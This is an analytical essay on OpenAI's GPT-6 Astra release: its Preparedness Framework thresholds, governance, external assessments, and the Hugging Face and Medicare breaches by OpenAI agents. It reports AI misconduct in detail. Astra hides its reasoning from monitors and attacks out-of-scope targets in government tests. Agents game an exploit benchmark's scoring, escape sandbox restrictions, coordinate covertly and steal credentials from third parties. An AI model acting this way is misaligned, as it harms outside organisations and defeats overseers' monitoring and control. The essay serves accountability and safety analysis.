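That framework is OpenAI's set of rules for its models' most dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

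The argument has five steps, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out at length:

1. Astra can find unknown security flaws and build attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This puts it at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It is at High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement.
2. Severe cyber harm could come about in two ways: a malicious user could direct Astra to attack something, or Astra could do so without authorisation.
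3. Against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, added monitors that block harmful replies, and restricts or bans suspicious accounts.
4. Against unauthorised actions, it trained Astra to stay within its instructions and added a monitor that can stop a task.
5. Together, these measures reduce the risk enough for release.

The evidence for the first step includes attacks on real software. In one test, Astra had to break into a widely used browser without hints from the experts supervising it. It had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

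For the third step, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent doesn't measure how often attackers would succeed in practice, because the test left out the monitors. For the fourth step, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises and placed a decoy nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of the assigned target. Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none.

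The fourth step also has a weakness, which OpenAI admits in its *Safety overview* (2026). The monitor relies partly on Astra's written reasoning, and Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol did. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says this finding comes from tests in which Astra was explicitly asked to evade monitoring. But the system card also describes a test in which staff told Astra to attack the decoy and mentioned a monitor, without asking it to hide anything. Astra wrote down less of its reasoning, and a monitor that saw only the reasoning missed some attacks, though it had caught every one when Astra had not been told about it. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all. OpenAI's product monitor sees both, so this result doesn't refute the argument, but it makes the argument depend more on the record of actions.

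### Conditions and revisions

The conclusion applies only to a restricted release. The standard version of Astra will check code for security problems and fix them, but it refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows an attacker could use a flaw. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that called for proof-of-concept exploits, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92 per cent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds the condition that OpenAI would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before deployment.

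The 2025 framework is stricter about development. Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It slowed development but did not stop it completely. After other OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. It was still rewriting the framework that month, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

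*Path to Astra* specifies what the safeguards must achieve, but only in general terms, such as that they must "robustly prevent" misuse. Readers can't tell what test result would have stopped the release.

OpenAI has revised its account since then. On 9 September it added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in every setting. On 29 September it extended the card to a new product with an appendix about always-on agents powered by Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases, was now requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

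### Who benefits from the release?

OpenAI's broadest answer to question 1 is its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The mission may apply directly to Astra, because the company's president, Greg Brockman, says in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. But "all of humanity" is not a usable answer, because nobody could check whether humanity had benefited. The documents also point to narrower groups.

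| Party | What it gains | What limits or reduces the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Paying users and businesses | Faster work on code, documents and research | Fees, and safety checks that sometimes interrupt legitimate work |
| Security defenders | Help with finding and fixing flaws | OpenAI at first reserved advanced work for a few testers |
| Makers and users of the software tested | Reports of previously unknown flaws | Covers only the products that were tested |
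| OpenAI and its investors | Income from subscriptions and usage | Delays, and the cost of monitoring |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Another model to offer on their cloud services | Depends on demand from their customers |

Most of the people OpenAI quotes on the launch page represent businesses, including the trading firm Jane Street and the legal software company Harvey. A week later, in a second announcement also called *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI described the model as "built for all the work businesses need to get done". Developers pay $10 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that Astra reads and $50 for every million it writes. A company whose agents read a billion tokens and write 100 million in a month would pay $15,000.

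Neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview mentions this income. The omission isn't sinister, since few people would look for prices in a safety statement. But the income matters for question 1, which is about whose interests the release serves, because OpenAI earns money from a product that it has itself judged safe enough to sell. OpenAI has also acted against its commercial interest by delaying Astra, paying for extra monitoring and refusing work that some customers would pay for. Commercial interest therefore didn't decide everything, though we can't tell from this how much it did decide.

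It is harder to say whether the release serves defenders. OpenAI calls helping them "a central pillar" of its approach to safety, yet they lose more than most users under the restrictions. A hospital's security officer with standard access can ask Astra to fix a flaw, but can't get a working demonstration to convince her managers that the flaw is dangerous. OpenAI has a good reason to withhold the demonstration, since an attacker could use it too. Still, the defenders who gained most at launch were the few testers with special access.

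OpenAI's answer to the question of who ought to be served is that the benefits of AI should be "broadly accessible". On its launch page, the company promised Astra to subscribers on four paid plans and to developers, but did not mention people who use ChatGPT for free. Access at launch therefore fell short of OpenAI's own standard, though wider access later would narrow the gap.

### Stated purpose and tracked consequences

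According to the launch page, Astra is for professional work, scientific discovery and computer security. Question 2 also covers consequences, so it matters which consequences OpenAI tracks.

For professional work, OpenAI mostly reports test scores. On one test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75. OpenAI also reports some results outside such tests. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. It also found previously unknown flaws in real software, which OpenAI reported to the software's maintainers.

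For safety, OpenAI tracks how often Astra refuses dangerous requests, exceeds its authority or misleads users. It also checks whether Astra refuses harmless requests, which matters to customers.

These figures give little evidence of whether the release achieves its wider purposes. OpenAI acknowledges that models like Astra help defenders find weaknesses faster but also make those weaknesses easier to exploit. Whether defenders benefit overall therefore depends on how quickly they fix the weaknesses the models find. The launch page and the two safety statements include no measure of that. Nobody could reasonably expect results on the first day, but OpenAI could have said what it would measure later, such as how many weaknesses Daybreak users fix and how long each fix takes.

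### How much harm counts as severe?

On the launch page, OpenAI judges Astra by how well it performs, and in the safety overview it mostly compares Astra with Sol. Being safer than Sol is welcome, but Astra could still cause more harm in total if people use it more. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the same ratio held in real use and people gave Astra three times as many tasks as Sol, the number of serious flags would rise by about half.

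The decision to release depends on a different test, which is whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An earlier version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had the same financial figure but referred to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". The new wording is more precise, but it excludes a disaster that kills 300 people, which the old wording might have covered. Although OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August, its September statements repeat the 2025 criteria for the Critical cyber level almost word for word, so it is reasonable to read them with the 2025 definition of severe harm.

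Severity is only one of five criteria OpenAI uses to decide which capabilities to track. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible way of leading to severe harm. The harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools available in 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that political persuasion does not meet these criteria, and handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

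OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, sets a much lower threshold for harm. Under it, the risks OpenAI must assess include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it reflects the company's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law. But on the size of harm, the Preparedness Framework is far less demanding. An incident that cost $100 billion would be 100 times the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s figure and still fall short of the Preparedness Framework's "hundreds of billions".

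Some invented cases show where the two lines fall.

| Case | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A computer worm disables hospitals in several countries and 3,000 patients die | Above the line | Above the line |
| An attack on a power grid kills 200 people and costs $8 billion | Below | Above the line |
| Ransomware closes ten hospitals; 30 patients die and the cost is $400 million | Below | Below |
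| Thieves steal $5 million from each of 1,000 companies, $5 billion in all | Below | Below, if each theft is a separate incident |
| Somebody publishes two million people's private messages, with no measurable financial loss | Below | Below |
| A campaign of false stories swings an election | Not a tracked category | Included, but OpenAI is still developing a way to assess it |

Under the Preparedness Framework, a harm below the first line cannot by itself count against release. But OpenAI says its safety measures also address less severe harms, and a refusal that stops an attack on a power grid would probably also stop one on ten hospitals.

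In places, OpenAI's practice is also stricter than its definition. According to the system card, one of the catastrophes it prepared for is an intrusion into the financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences", which could be well below hundreds of billions. OpenAI also treats any unauthorised attack by Astra on an outside system as harmful, regardless of how much damage it causes.

The definition can still affect which failures seem tolerable. In its discussion of biological weapons, OpenAI says it is less concerned about a single reply getting past one layer of defence, because an attacker would probably need help with many steps. This reasoning makes sense for a weapon that could kill thousands, but less so for a theft from a small company, where one good reply might be enough.

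### The case for a high line

OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the aim as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". This is a serious argument, because the framework can require a company to withhold a model or stop developing it, and if any foreseeable death triggered those measures, hardly any widely used technology would pass. A short list of risks also lets specialists study each one thoroughly. A team that had to investigate every kind of online fraud might have less time for a worm that could shut down hospitals across a continent.

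These are good reasons to treat catastrophes separately, but they don't show that only a catastrophe should be able to stop a release. OpenAI accepts this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. It could therefore keep the high threshold for halting development and also explain publicly why Astra's risks fall below the lower threshold for withholding release. *Path to Astra* makes its claim only under the Preparedness Framework.

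A high line also needs a clear standard of proof. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, complains that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the High safeguards. The critic's "ought" answer is a standard clear enough for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI had met it. The same complaint applies to "sufficiently minimize" in the case for Astra, since readers don't know how much risk remained or how much would have been too much.

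### Other answers to question 3

The regulators' "ought" answer, as OpenAI presents it in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion. It would put the attack on the power grid inside the boundary but leave out the ten hospitals. A hospital patient might reasonably want an even lower threshold.

On the launch page, customers praise Astra for its usefulness in their work. John Crepezzi of Jane Street says its code needs less revision before use, and Niko Grupen of Harvey says it notices unsupported assumptions in legal work. OpenAI chose these quotations for an advertisement, so they show what some customers value but not how much risk customers in general would accept.

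Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that AI safety experts want to know how Astra achieves its results, because it seems to do less of its thinking in writing. OpenAI's system card includes evidence of this from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. When told to control the form or content of its reasoning, Astra complied in 93 per cent of samples, and Sol in 48 per cent. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it warned that the maths result might be inflated if Astra had seen the problems before.

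Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests, but its reasoning is harder to follow, which is a step back if improvement includes reasoning that people can follow. OpenAI says keeping its models' reasoning open to monitoring is a core goal of its research. It reported the decline and released the model, which suggests that it treats visible reasoning as desirable but not as a condition of release.

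## GPT-6 Astra: who decides, and whose knowledge counts

Readable reasoning will become a condition of release only if the people who set OpenAI's conditions make it one. Questions 4 to 6 concern who those people are and what else the company controls. Questions 7 to 9 concern whose knowledge OpenAI used when it judged Astra safe, and what it relied on for assurance.

### The path of a release decision

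In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI describes how a model gets from testing to release:

1. Staff test the model's dangerous capabilities and write a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more study.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or different terms of release.
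4. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person he designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board itself can reverse the decision.

Under the newer wording of question 4, which concerns control over the conditions of success, Astra's decision-maker is Sam Altman, the chief executive, or his delegate. The same person decides what resources the safeguards get.

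The advisory group has less power than its place in the sequence suggests. The leadership appoints the group's members for a year at a time, chooses its chair and can decide without it. Members who depend on the chief executive for reappointment may hesitate to oppose him. But any employee can request a summary of the group's recommendation, so he would find it hard to overrule the group unnoticed.

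The board can overrule him, but the framework doesn't require its approval before a release. A committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board reviews such decisions. The foundation says the committee oversees safety and security across all of OpenAI, including the commercial company. Zico Kolter chairs it. The foundation has added Paul Christiano, who worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He will also attend the commercial company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

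The attorneys general of California and Delaware have answered the "ought" question of how directors should decide. They allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose, in return for 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about the restructuring, is that directors must consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. This rule gives directors a reason to stop a profitable release, but it doesn't specify how much risk the mission allows.

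### Who can rewrite the thresholds?

The older wording of question 4 defines the decision-maker as whoever can change the measure of improvement. For Astra, that measure consists mainly of the framework's thresholds and the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. Proposed changes to either go to the advisory group for a recommendation and then to the leadership, as releases do. In the invented city, the transport committee could change the measure, while the director ran the vans. At OpenAI, one person can fill both roles unless the board intervenes.

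OpenAI has used this power before. In the 2025 revision, it moved nuclear and radiological risks from the list of capabilities it tracks for every major model to a list for further research, arguing that the necessary expertise is classified and the materials are hard to get. The argument may be good, but the process did not require OpenAI to convince anyone outside the company.

The 2026 revision of OpenAI's framework shows why timing matters. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI would revise the framework because it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. Most of the framework was almost three years old by then,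 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level and declared its safeguards sufficient under the framework.

OpenAI had expected to finish such an update before any model became that dangerous. An earlier standard would have been a firmer commitment, because a company that writes its Critical standard while it has a Critical model waiting knows which requirements the model can meet.

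Nothing in these documents suggests that OpenAI lowered the standard to suit Astra. The changes it announced in August were stricter. It now wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it isolated Astra's training and testing more thoroughly from the internet. OpenAI's system card also describes an alignment check that can block a model from internal use. OpenAI can therefore use its power to amend the rules to make them stricter, but outsiders depend on the company's choice each time.

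The people who apply the rules may have changed in the same month. According to an entry in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups. The entry is weak evidence because it is a computer-generated summary of a news article. Even if it is accurate, reassigning the work does not necessarily mean that OpenAI is doing less of it.

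OpenAI's own answer to the "ought" question is that the framework needs "internal and external accountability" if the public and governments are to trust it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act provides a little external accountability. A large developer that makes a material change to the safety framework required by the Act must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public therefore learns the reasons after the change is made and has no vote on it.

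### What OpenAI controls

Questions 5 and 6 divide the conditions of success into those that OpenAI controls and those that it doesn't.

| Condition | Who controls it | What happened with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Access to advanced cyber functions | OpenAI | A few testers came first, with wider access for defenders to follow |
| Release date | OpenAI | It delayed the release, and two days beforehand still would not name a date |
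| Training runs | OpenAI | It paused some in August and again in September |
| Attempts at misuse | Users and attackers | OpenAI can refuse requests and ban accounts, but people can keep trying |
| Rivals' models | Other developers | OpenAI cannot make them adopt its safeguards |
| Law | Legislatures, regulators and courts | California sued OpenAI in November over its safety record |

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the refusal to name a date, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the lawsuit.

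The pauses are the best evidence of how much OpenAI controls. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from working on tasks where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to run code, then decided task by task what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for successful actions. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to *Path to Astra*.

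The next pause came within weeks. A model in training got past network restrictions on 20 September and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November account of its safeguards. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since described a control room from which staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

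OpenAI showed that it could delay training, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", so the pace of training belongs among its resources. It could not pause indefinitely without losing ground to rivals, but it had more room to wait than AI developers sometimes suggest when they argue that competition leaves them no time.

The September incident is harder to classify. OpenAI chose the training run and built the network, but it did not choose what the model did there. The model's behaviour is closer to the van company's booking rules, which lay outside the city's control only because of a contract the city had signed. Listing it with the weather or a rival's plans, as something that merely happens to the company, would be misleading.

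### If a rival releases a model without safeguards

A clause in the framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI announced a revision of the framework in August but has not publicly replaced the 2025 text, so the clause appears to remain in force, though *Path to Astra* does not invoke it.

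OpenAI reasons that a rival's release would raise the risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI could reduce it. Strict safeguards might then do less good and more harm. If criminals already had an unprotected model as capable as Astra, refusing to help a hospital's security officer demonstrate a flaw would do little to stop them and would leave her at a disadvantage.

But the clause changes the boundary by letting rivals' conduct help set the measure of improvement. That conduct normally belongs to the decision environment, as something OpenAI has to cope with. Under the clause, a model that failed OpenAI's test could pass it two days later, with the same safeguards and the same potential victims, because another company had released something in the meantime.

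Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival's model leads to 100 serious attacks a year, and OpenAI's model would add one with its present safeguards or three with looser ones. Loosening them would raise the total from 101 to 103, or about 2 per cent, which OpenAI might not consider a meaningful increase. Without the rival, the same decision would triple the total, from one to three, although the harm to the victims of the two extra attacks would be the same.

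The requirement to remain more protective than the rival makes it harder for developers to keep loosening their safeguards in response to each other. If two developers both followed the clause, the laxer one could not use the stricter one's release as a reason to relax further. But if the rival had no safeguards, almost any safeguards would be more protective, so OpenAI would need the condition on overall risk to limit how far it relaxed its own.

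OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met these conditions. Ulrich and Reynolds's argument for accountability suggests that someone else should confirm that it has. The advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are enough, so rivals can affect the result even when OpenAI doesn't use the clause.

### Who tested Astra, and what counted as evidence

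OpenAI's staff produced most of the results in *Path to Astra*. Outside testers tried to trick the model into helping with attacks, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested a version before release. Under the framework, OpenAI decides when it needs outside knowledge. It seeks outside evaluation if it decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available, and the advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion.

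On question 8, about what counts as relevant knowledge, OpenAI was careful in at least one case. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of its ability to exploit known security flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, Sol. It also exploited two flaws that nobody had reported, and OpenAI began disclosing them to the software's maintainers.

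The Institute's most important result is that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). These were supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or a supplier that it trusts. The testers ran the whole exercise in simulation and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous cyber activity.

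In OpenAI's decoy tests, by contrast, Sol tried to attack out-of-scope targets 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Part of the reversal may be because OpenAI counted attempts, while the Institute counted completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as willingness. If both models had tried in 30 per cent of runs, and Astra nearly always succeeded while Sol succeeded one time in five, the results would have been close to the Institute's. But skill cannot explain the gap between Astra's zero in OpenAI's tests and its 29.2 per cent in the Institute's simulation, because a model has to attempt an attack to complete it. Astra's restraint in the decoy tests evidently did not carry over to the simulation.

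The result doesn't show how often the released product attacks anyone, or how many such attacks the safeguards would stop. Customers use a later version with the classifiers on, and few of them set tasks like the Institute's. If 1,000 real tasks resembled the test, Astra would attack in about 292 of them. Safeguards would let about 3 of those attacks through if they stopped 99 per cent, and about 29 if they stopped 90 per cent. The argument for release therefore depends heavily on the percentage stopped, especially for any customers whose cyber safeguards are less strict.

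The result became public on 28 September, 25 days after the release. The publication date doesn't show when OpenAI learnt of the result, but early customers had to decide without it.

The Institute tested Astra with the classifiers off, which implies an "ought" answer to question 8, that a model's own restraint should count as evidence separately from the safeguards around it. OpenAI seems to agree. *Path to Astra* says that safeguards "cannot replace good alignment" and that OpenAI wants future models to be so well aligned that they never trigger the safeguards. On the Institute's evidence, the version of Astra it tested was some way from that goal.

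### Assessors inside the company

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic had made a similar offer. OpenAI's 16 November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names the four organisations that will take part.

| Organisation | What it will assess | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
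| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

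These details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how access affects what counts as knowledge. Apollo's staff may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. OpenAI may also remove confidential information from the reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

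A company has reasons for such rules, since an employee may be mistaken or may reveal something that helps an attacker. Apollo also won the right to describe its limits and to report any refusal to confirm a statement. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what it was.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Like the drivers of the old bus, these employees know things that outsiders can miss.

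Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI dismissed, was the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says the company is quietly walking back Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is hardly neutral, but Apollo's published terms support its point about OpenAI's control.

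OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. METR proposed a standard in October, saying that outside researchers should ideally have access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including access to training code. This "ought" answer is close to what Altman promised. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed.

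OpenAI also announced the assessments 74 days after it released Astra, so they could not have informed the decision to release it. And as thezvi points out, none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which an outsider would need to know to assess the path from the advisory group to the board.

### Which assurances could be false guarantors?

An assurance becomes a false guarantor when someone relies on it for more than it can support. OpenAI's decoy tests are good evidence that Astra avoids one kind of misbehavior that was common in Sol. But given the Institute's result, they cannot support a general claim that Astra stays within its instructions.

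OpenAI also says that tests it ran afterwards indicate the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That may well be true, but the agents attacked from a research environment where those safeguards were not in use, so the claim offers no assurance about development. The tests also concern an attack that OpenAI already understood, so passing them does not show that the company could stop the next one.

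Restricted access is a stronger protection while it lasts, because a few vetted testers are much less likely than millions of customers to misuse Astra's advanced functions. It will weaken as OpenAI admits more defenders, and vetting does little to protect against an attack that the model starts by itself.

Monitoring can give assurance only about the kinds of behaviour on which somebody has tested it.

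The approval process is itself a guarantor, because OpenAI presents its conclusion as reached "under our Preparedness Framework". The process makes staff write down the risks and lets a group of senior people question them. But it cannot assure outsiders that the remaining risk is small, because OpenAI has not published how small it had to be. For this reason, the online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", although the critique prefers the 2025 version to the previous one.

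### What the law asks of outside audits

Existing rules give several "ought" answers of differing strength about outside assurance. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The European Union's code of practice goes further and calls for signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks. It allows exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for such evaluators and found none.

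In September, OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that under the accord it "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls", and that the November programme supports this commitment. Altman's promise was about access rather than controls.

All three would bring more outside knowledge into the answer to question 7. None would give an outside assessor the power to stop a release, which the riders' association wanted its independent panel to have. If Apollo or METR reported next year that a model was unsafe, the decision whether to release it would still belong to OpenAI's chief executive, and after him to the board.

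## People affected but not involved: the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches

OpenAI's process for releasing a model gives no role to outsiders who suffer when one of its models misbehaves. Outsiders did suffer in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser) got into other organisations' systems while working for OpenAI. Ulrich's last three questions are about who spoke for the people affected, whether they could object, and whose idea of improvement prevailed.

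### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts public and private AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using 898 exercises known as ExploitGym. It had tried to isolate the test environment from the internet, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) identifies GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model as the two models behind the attack on Hugging Face. The research model, which only a few employees used and OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage.

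Some of the exercises may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of them in OpenAI's tests, and agents working on those were especially likely to look for a way to pass without solving them. They found a route to the internet and a place to leave messages for one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for the solutions. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions would not stop an agent that was studying the scoring program.

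Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code inside Hugging Face's systems, copied four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys. Other people were affected too:

- Some Hugging Face users had accidentally left their login credentials exposed on the internet. One agent found 14 of these in a public dataset and passed them to the others.
- An agent copied a few rows of somebody's private dataset into a public one.
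- A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had an application that anyone could reach without a password. Agents took control of it and used it to relay their traffic.
- Agents stored stolen credentials and files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1".

OpenAI says the attack did not affect its products or its own customers' data. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials and reconstruct about 17,600 events. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an online news article, reports that Hugging Face reconstructed the events with a Chinese open-weight model on its own hardware, because AI providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets.

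### The Medicare files

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. At a hearing on 6 October, the company called its response "not good enough".

Opening files does less visible damage than taking over a server. But if the files contained personal details, the people they described had at least as much reason as Hugging Face to want an early warning, because nobody can replace an exposed medical history the way Hugging Face could replace a stolen password.

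### When the affected parties heard

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Access began | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI connected it with its own agents | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI told the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from access to notice | 9 days | 84 days |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. In the Medicare case, it waited at least 10 days and perhaps as many as 40.

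Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, though it did not know which model was responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI realised that its agents might be the attackers, because the credentials it had found in their files matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced.

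OpenAI could have known sooner. On about 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software store. They repaired it, and the cyber tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

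OpenAI did warn one outside company promptly. On 6 July, it told JFrog, which makes the software store, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting a flaw to the company that must fix it, but OpenAI had no comparable routine for recognising that an agent's behaviour might endanger a company it had never been asked to test.

### Who spoke for the people affected?

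Hugging Face was able to speak for itself. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

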